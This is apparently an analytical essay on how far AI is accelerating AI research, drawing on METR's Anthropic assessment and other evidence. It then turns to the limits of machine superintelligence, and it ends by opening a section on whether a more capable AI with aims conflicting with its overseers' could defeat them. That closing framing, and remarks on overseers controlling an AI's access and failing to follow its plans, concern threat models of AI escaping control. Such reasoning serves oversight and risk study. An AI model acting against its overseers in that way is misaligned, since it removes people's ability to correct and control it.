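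The eightfold increase in code may still be evidence of faster research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that it implies coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. As an illustration, suppose research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives twice as much research. If output grows with the square root instead, it gives about 2.8 times as much. But Kwa had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, which is in doubt. Others at METR disagreed with him.

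Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest and largest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found a large gain plausible.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a strict interpretation of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes four times as much code doesn't meet this standard if coding was only half of the job. Redwood considered a gain of this kind very unlikely.

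In *wunan's Shortform*, the blogger wunan didn't believe an earlier claim that heavy users of Anthropic's models were twice as productive. Wunan's reason was that people overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's trial found.

### What the agents can do on their own

Some of Anthropic's tests don't rely on self-reports. The company repeatedly gave its models code that trains a small AI model and asked them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The gain is large, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and AI has tended to do best on tasks of that kind.

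A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and they designed all the experiments themselves, though people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

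Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

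Anthropic deliberately chose moments when a staff member had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the staff. The rise from 51 to 64 is more informative, because every model faced the same moments. It suggests that AI is getting better at choosing the next step, though choosing a whole research programme remains much harder.

### How much of the research does AI do?

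In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", and put it at 26 percent (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives details that make the figure easier to interpret.

Anthropic rated how much AI was used in its work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, similar to the levels of self-driving for cars. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

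By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of it fully autonomously. Rating errors probably don't explain all of such a steep rise, but a Claude model did the rating, and models sometimes prefer their own work. More importantly, the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI takes over a quarter of a project and the other three quarters take as long as before, the project gets at most a third faster.

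OpenAI had released its own figures eleven days earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

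OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the workday figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't show that OpenAI has in effect quadrupled its research staff, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

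Other figures measure results a little more directly. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers also had far more computing power. Agents were succeeding at more of their tasks, but they did very little high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

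### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

If AI helps researchers, new models should improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this and is the most direct evidence so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

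The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the trend in model scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with the trend after that, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

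These numbers come from well-specified tasks. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. Epoch AI's trials with its own research tasks suggest that a model could improve on such tests without improving as much at messy work.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

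Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers, a reasonable worry that both safety advocates and competitors might have. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where it matters most.

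METR was fairly open about the pressures on that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

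### A faster climb or one big step?

A new family of unusually large models can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, jump by an extra 10 when the new family arrives, and then go on rising by 15 a year. A single line drawn through the scores from just before and just after the jump will be steeper than 15 points a year.

Mythos Preview could have been such a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its scores, raised the possibility that Anthropic had used an unusual amount of computing power to train it, in which case progress might later slow again. It also noted that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its own benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a single step, but he thinks the unreleased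 models in METR's data rule it out.

The blogger dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos and then a climb 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data quite well. Starting the steeper climb ten weeks after Anthropic first had Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, made it 1.69 times as steep. dprkay concluded that the pace may well have doubled by now, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times the old pace.

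This seems like a good reason to lower METR's estimate slightly for the whole year. But it offers little reassurance about the present, because the pace has risen from 1.5 times normal in the spring to twice normal now.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which people had trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

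### From double the progress to ten times the uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra notes that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling total progress means going from two units to four. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their usual amount. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of progress, their contribution has to rise only 2.5-fold. She uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

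Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra's last step is to account for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that makes two years' progress in one year also uses up two years' worth of the easier ideas. Hiring has not sped up to match, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the necessary uplift after several months of this is perhaps 10 times.

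Cotra compares tenfold uplift to each researcher doing everything ten times faster, including reading and thinking. This is more than a researcher would gain from nine extra colleagues, because people working together get in each other's way. It is the same as Redwood's strict standard, but with a tenfold speedup instead of a fourfold one.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the results of the first two steps, on the assumption that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally. It leaves out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

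| Speed-up of overall progress caused by AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So the range of speeds that wouldn't surprise METR covers anything from a modest improvement to a very large one. The figure of 1.7 comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimated AI's contribution to the doubling if METR's guess of 80 per cent is right. One way to get 1.7 is to split the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2, with 2^0.8 (about 1.7) for AI and 2^0.2 (about 1.15) for everything else.

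The choice of a square root matters just as much. If labour counted for two thirds of research instead of half, tripling the pace would take an uplift of about 5. If it counted for one third, it would take 27. And if labour and experiment compute were strong complements, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implied, even unlimited extra labour might not triple the pace. Either that estimate is wrong or something other than labour caused much of the acceleration.

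Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models now give them an uplift of about 12 times. The agreement is some evidence for the estimate, since she derived it from test scores rather than staff reports. But METR's trial showed how wrong such reports can be, and Cotra's assumptions could have produced many other numbers. It's probably safer to conclude that uplift at Anthropic is well above 2 than that it's close to 10.

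### Twice as fast without a runaway

AI could double the pace of progress even if the feedback loop were far too weak to sustain itself. Suppose hiring and new computers alone would produce one unit of progress, and each unit lets AI add another half. That half then leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on. The total approaches two units, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help.

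Fermi's reactor could have behaved like this below its threshold if a steady outside source of neutrons kept it going. With a loop of this strength, progress would slow if Anthropic stopped hiring and buying computers.

If each unit of progress leads to s further units, each initial unit produces a total of 1/(1 − s) units, as long as s is below 1. Progress is twice as fast when s is 0.5 and five times as fast when s is 0.8. When s reaches 1, the total has no limit and the acceleration becomes self-sustaining. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, s is about 0.4.

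About two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each unit of capability was making research at most 9 per cent more productive. A self-sustaining loop would need 15 per cent, so the loop was at about 0.6 of the threshold strength. A steady loop of that strength would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as outside inputs could alone. METR's doubling is roughly what this estimate should have led people to expect, and it gives no reason by itself to think that AI has crossed the threshold.

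The calculation assumes that the loop's strength stays constant and that its effects have had time to add up, and neither is likely to be true now. Cunningham and colleagues expected the loop to strengthen as models improved. A speed-up that kept growing while staff and computing power stayed fixed would be much better evidence of a runaway, but no company has held them fixed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each stage of the loop. He thinks a moderate rise in capability has recently produced a surprisingly large increase in useful research labour, so he now considers that stage stronger than he did before. He has changed his view only slightly on the next stage, from labour to total research effort. Reaching a doubling rules out the view that a shortage of experiment compute makes extra labour almost useless, but the shortage could still limit progress later. He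 also thinks part of the recent progress came from methods that happened to make AI easier to improve, which is slight evidence of better returns to research.

In a revised version, Davidson stresses that the evidence points both to earlier automation of AI research and to a higher chance of an intelligence explosion afterwards. He considers the first change large and the second moderate. Earlier automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, since even fully automated research can slow down.

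### Why the same numbers convince some people and not others

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far the automation of AI research could go. Experts disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions about how research works, and new data could fit more than one of their views. METR's results have mostly been consistent with more than one view. People who expect runaway progress see a curve that has started to bend upwards, while people who expect bottlenecks see AI taking over the easily checked work first, as they predicted, with the harder work not yet automated.

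Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, have nonetheless changed their views, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a chance of under 4 per cent that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

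Their methods don't all agree. Extending the recent trend in research judgement points to the second half of 2027, while extending staff members' own estimates of uplift points to mid-2028. All of these estimates depend on trends that are only months old. The model was also so far off in November that its December estimates deserve some suspicion, and Lifland and colleagues say they reached no strong conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

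Mowshowitz was less surprised, and wondered why so many others were. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, so people who trusted the companies' own statements had less to learn from METR.

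### What Anthropic told the public

METR has twice found serious problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence, so it is fair to question how far to trust those statements. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

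METR also thought the argument missed the more basic point that AI can speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it can do all of the research itself. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative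 than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

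Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared the policy with METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met the threshold. They disagree partly about whether AI caused the acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for thinking it did.

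## How far beyond human ability could a machine go?

AI might level off a little above the best people, or it might get so far ahead that they could no longer follow what it was doing. Faster progress could lead to either outcome. The end point is hard to predict partly because a machine could be better than people in several ways, and these have different limits.

### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book, and the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do.

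Suppose a proof would take one mathematician 100 years. A machine that thinks 100 times faster would finish it in a year. A hundred machines working at human speed would also need a year if they could divide the work perfectly, but if a tenth of it had to be done in sequence, they would need almost eleven years. A machine that thinks better, not just faster, might find a different proof that takes an afternoon.

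Physics allows machines to run much faster than brains. According to Shortform, a website that summarises books, Bostrom notes that signals in the brain travel at about 120 metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light, over two million times faster. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern chip runs through billions of cycles. These ratios exaggerate the advantage, because a neuron does more than a transistor and a model needs an enormous number of calculations to produce one word. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI company, gives a more useful comparison in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, which is 80 times faster if he works 40 hours a week.

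A human brain has to fit inside a skull. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes just over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light travels more than 300 kilometres. A machine could therefore be far larger than a brain without its parts taking longer to communicate.

Energy supply and easy copying could make it possible to run AI researchers in large numbers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Today's chips are much less efficient than brains, but even if matching one researcher took 20,000 watts, the data centre could run 5,000 of them, enough to staff a large research institute. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas each new human scientist takes more than twenty years to train.

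Copies tend to make the same mistakes, though. Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, their average forecast is typically wrong by only 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is wrong by about 7 points, and adding a million more forecasters hardly helps.

The physical case for better quality of thought is weaker. Elephants have larger brains than people but are no better at mathematics. A more promising argument starts from human weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) mentions our very limited working memory, our slow reading and arithmetic, and how quickly we forget what we have learned. A mathematician who could hold a thousand equations in mind might notice a pattern that nobody would find by looking at five at a time. These weaknesses are a reason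 to expect some gain in quality, but they don't let us calculate how much.

### Does the environment set the limit?

In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought our environment, rather than our brains, currently limited our intelligence. A child with Newton's brain who grew up without writing or numbers would not have invented calculus.

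Bostrom took nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. He pointed out that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

There is good evidence for both views. Jebari and Lundborg pointed out that human technique has improved far more than human intelligence, which supports Chollet. But a chimpanzee can learn very little from a library, which supports Bostrom. Brains that evolved for foraging can also do quantum mechanics, so a mind can be general enough to go well beyond the situation that shaped it.

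The best reply to Chollet is that developers already give AI much of the environment that people rely on. If he is right that environment matters so much, a machine's abilities will depend heavily on what people connect it to. Controlling that access would therefore help overseers, but this dependence doesn't limit the machine's abilities to just above human level.

### Better at what?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected to the idea of "smarter than humans" in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), arguing that intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and a squirrel by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns. He expected AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

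Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop a similar view in more detail. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Since there are countless possible goals and environments, any overall score depends on how much weight each one gets.

Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, while system B scores 60 and 65. A has the higher average, 65 to 62.5, if both subjects count equally, but B leads by about 63 to 57 if planning counts double. Neither weighting is more correct, so whether a graph of "intelligence" rises exponentially may depend on which weights somebody chose.

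But even without a single scale, a machine could be better at everything that matters. If system C scores 95 and 90, it beats both A and B whatever the weights are. Kelly anticipated this argument and objected that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no general-purpose mind can outperform specialists. This would be a stronger objection if an AI system had to be a single mind, but an agent can run a chess program to play chess and a proof checker to check a proof. Kelly also noted that no single industrial machine can beat a person at every physical task, although machines as a class can. People still lost their jobs to these machines.

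Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of abilities is unfamiliar. An image classifier can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, yet fail when a picture is changed in ways no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject some critics' view that such failures prove the classifier isn't intelligent. They compare the failures to optical illusions, which people don't regard as proof of their own stupidity. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to features that are really in the pictures but that people can't see.

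Some expect people to keep certain advantages for as long as brains and AI systems work differently. Results so far from Epoch AI's hand-graded research tasks support this, since models that can prove famous theorems still struggled to pick out key findings. But developers can train AI on its known weaknesses, so today's weaknesses may not last.

AI's strangeness also makes it harder to judge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who wait for AI to resemble a normal human may be caught off guard. A system could be far better than people at finding security flaws, for example, and still make mistakes a child would avoid.

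### Thinking and finding out

Kelly's other main objection was to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Biologists can't work out how cells age just by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and somebody still has to check them against the real thing.

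Kelly is right that experiments impose a limit, but most people don't work anywhere near it. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will take about 43 years on average to find it. If it instead mixes half of them and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the right one. Ten such tests are enough, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The laboratory can also choose all ten mixtures in advance and run the tests at the same time, which takes one month.

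Nothing in this example requires superhuman intelligence, but it shows how much time a better plan can save. It also shows that no plan can produce an answer in less than a month if the bacteria take a month to respond.

Kelly also asked what evidence there was that people weren't already at the maximum. That was a fair question in 2017, but there is now such evidence from mathematics for at least one kind of thinking. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that AI can now do the part of mathematical research that involves solving hard problems "far better than any human". Harvey works on multiplication algorithms, so he is well placed to judge.

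### Could a machine have ideas that are closed to us?

The physicist David Deutsch offers a different reason to doubt that machines could be superior in quality. He argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. If so, a machine could think faster and remember more than people, but it couldn't have ideas that people were unable to understand.

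His argument draws on the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A person with enough pencils and paper can follow the steps of any program, including an AI model. On this view, people have a kind of ability that chimpanzees lack, but no machine could have a further kind that people lack.

Kelly gives the best practical reply, although he was writing about whether silicon could reproduce human thought. He points out that all thinking is equivalent only if you ignore time. A large AI chip can do around a million billion simple calculations in a second. A person doing one calculation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to do the same number.

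Following the steps is also different from understanding them. You could work through a program that translates Chinese without learning a word of Chinese. Deutsch's claim about explanation therefore goes beyond what the theory of computation proves. He could answer that people don't need to follow every step, because they can invent concepts that shorten a long argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a test of this. At ten seconds a line, a person working eight hours a day would take about 16 years to read its 17 million lines, but Rubinstein's unfinished guide is only 265 pages long.

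Nobody knows whether every useful idea has a short explanation. Deutsch may well be right that people could eventually understand anything, but an overseer who has a week to assess a machine's plan can't count on understanding it in time. A large enough advantage in speed and memory would therefore look a lot like an advantage in quality of thought.

### Walls made of mathematics

Some tasks require a minimum number of steps that no intelligence can reduce. The best recent example is the Fourier transform, which takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, and works out how strong each frequency is. The obvious method takes about n² steps, or a trillion steps for a million measurements.

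In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps. The logarithm here is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. When n is a million, that is about 20, so the transform takes about 20 million steps, 50,000 times fewer than the earlier method needed. MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio software all use the fast Fourier transform.

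For about sixty years nobody fundamentally improved on Cooley and Tukey's fast Fourier transform. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a slight improvement, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November it released a much larger one. According to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the new method needs about n times the square root of log n steps to process n measurements. Ignoring constant factors, a million measurements would take about 4.5 million steps, compared with about 20 million for Cooley and Tukey's method.

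The same paper proves that no method can use fewer steps, apart from a possible difference that grows more slowly than any fixed power of the logarithm. The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this problem. Each step in such a circuit takes two available numbers, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. Earlier proofs of a minimum needed extra restrictions. A 1973 proof, for instance, assumed that no constant was larger than 1.

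In Maier's outline of the proof, a circuit that computed the Fourier transform in too few steps would make it possible to split the grid of numbers defining the transform into a highly repetitive part and a part that is almost all zeros. The grid can't be split this way, so no such circuit exists.

AI thus beat sixty years of human effort, but it reached a limit in the same paper. Cooley and Tukey had already made most of the possible reduction in steps, which left little room for improvement. Even with a trillion measurements, the new method would take only about 6.3 times fewer steps than theirs.

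Practical gains will probably be smaller still. The theoretical model ignores the time spent moving data, which makes up most of the running time of real programs. Vitalik (2026) notes in *What AI math is like* that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are "galactic", meaning their constant factors are so large that they don't help at any practical input size.

A machine may also be able to avoid a limit on one problem by solving an easier one. The minimum amount of work applies to calculating every frequency in a recording exactly, but a program that needs only the few strongest frequencies can often find them with much less.

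Experts have been poor at guessing where such limits are. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each n wide, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Many computer scientists were confident that the power of n could be reduced almost to 2, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4. For grids 10,000 wide, that means about a billion steps instead of the hundred million they had hoped for. Experts were too pessimistic about multiplying ordinary whole numbers. Harvey says most of them thought n log n steps was the best possible for two n-digit numbers, but AI found a method that needs fewer when the numbers are large enough.

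Without a proof, a widespread belief that people have reached the limit is weak evidence that they have. Most tasks are unlikely to have a proof either way, because nobody can state "design a good drug" or "write a convincing letter" as precisely as the Fourier transform.

### Chaos

Chaos limits how far ahead a machine can predict, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow until the forecast is useless. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than this, so the gain would be smaller.

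Greater intelligence doesn't remove the limits that chaos places on prediction. But chaos doesn't affect everything, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Chaos also limits prediction more than control. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it responds to changes as they happen. Similarly, a machine that responds quickly might manage very well in a world it can't predict.

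### How much better can judgement get?

Forecasting world events is a good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answer in advance, and forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Researchers can also compare AI with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The comparison therefore found no clear difference in accuracy, but it doesn't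 rule one out.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone although they do better in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses, and the Institute itself acknowledged that the comparison was growing less reliable.

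Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think each event is. GPT-4.5, an earlier model, produced forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August and found that none of them, including both the best AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast, reliably beat the market prices.

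The forecasting site Metaculus provides a more current comparison, because its professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best AI systems, as a team, trailed ten professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. The last gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

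People still did better in the individual rankings, where professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Adding more AI systems made the AI team worse. With all 274 systems, it trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

AI did even better in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, where de Neufville found that AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places on 20 August. He credits their speed more than their judgement. One system did research that most human forecasters would not have had time for, interpreting election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents and following Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travel.

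These results put AI roughly level with the best people, which could mean that both are close to a ceiling or that AI is on its way past them. Forecasting scores help show how much room there might be to improve. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster with perfect judgement will say 70 per cent and score 0.21 on average, only 0.01 better than one who says 60 per cent.

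Better information can help much more. If a document buried on a government website raises the chance from 70 to 95 per cent, a forecaster who reads it can expect a score of about 0.05. So forecasters may have little left to gain from weighing familiar evidence better, and much more to gain from finding evidence that others missed. That fits de Neufville's account of where AI does well.

AI systems are also weaker on less standard questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more for planning, because a planner has to know what each action would lead to.

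The best AI forecasters are as good as the best human ones, but both have underestimated AI's progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI had solved two of them by late November.

### Where the room is

Machines have the most room to surpass people in work where thinking is the slow part and mistakes are easy to discover. Mathematics and software are the clearest cases. Reading is another, since no human team can read every relevant document in every language before making a decision. Designing experiments probably belongs here too, as long as the experiments are quick to run.

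A machine could do little better than people at tasks they already perform in close to the proven minimum number of steps, such as computing a Fourier transform. It also couldn't beat them at tasks they have solved completely, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful adult can always force at least a draw. Long-range weather forecasts can improve little because weather is chaotic, and drug trials can speed up little because patients' bodies take time to respond.

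Judgement about world events seems to lie in between. On ordinary questions, better reasoning alone may improve little on the best human forecasters, though better information could help a good deal. But a team of superforecasters may need weeks and thousands of dollars to answer one hard question. A machine that was no more accurate could answer hundreds of them in a day, and redo them whenever the news changed.

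## Would greater ability be enough to defeat people who hold the power?

Even if a machine can answer hundreds of hard questions in a day, people still control the police, the banks and its electricity supply, and could use them against it. The claim that overseers could lose control therefore depends on how far ability can make up for a lack of resources. The arguments on both sides assume that the machine's aims conflict with its overseers' aims, because otherwise there would be no contest.

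### The case that ability would win

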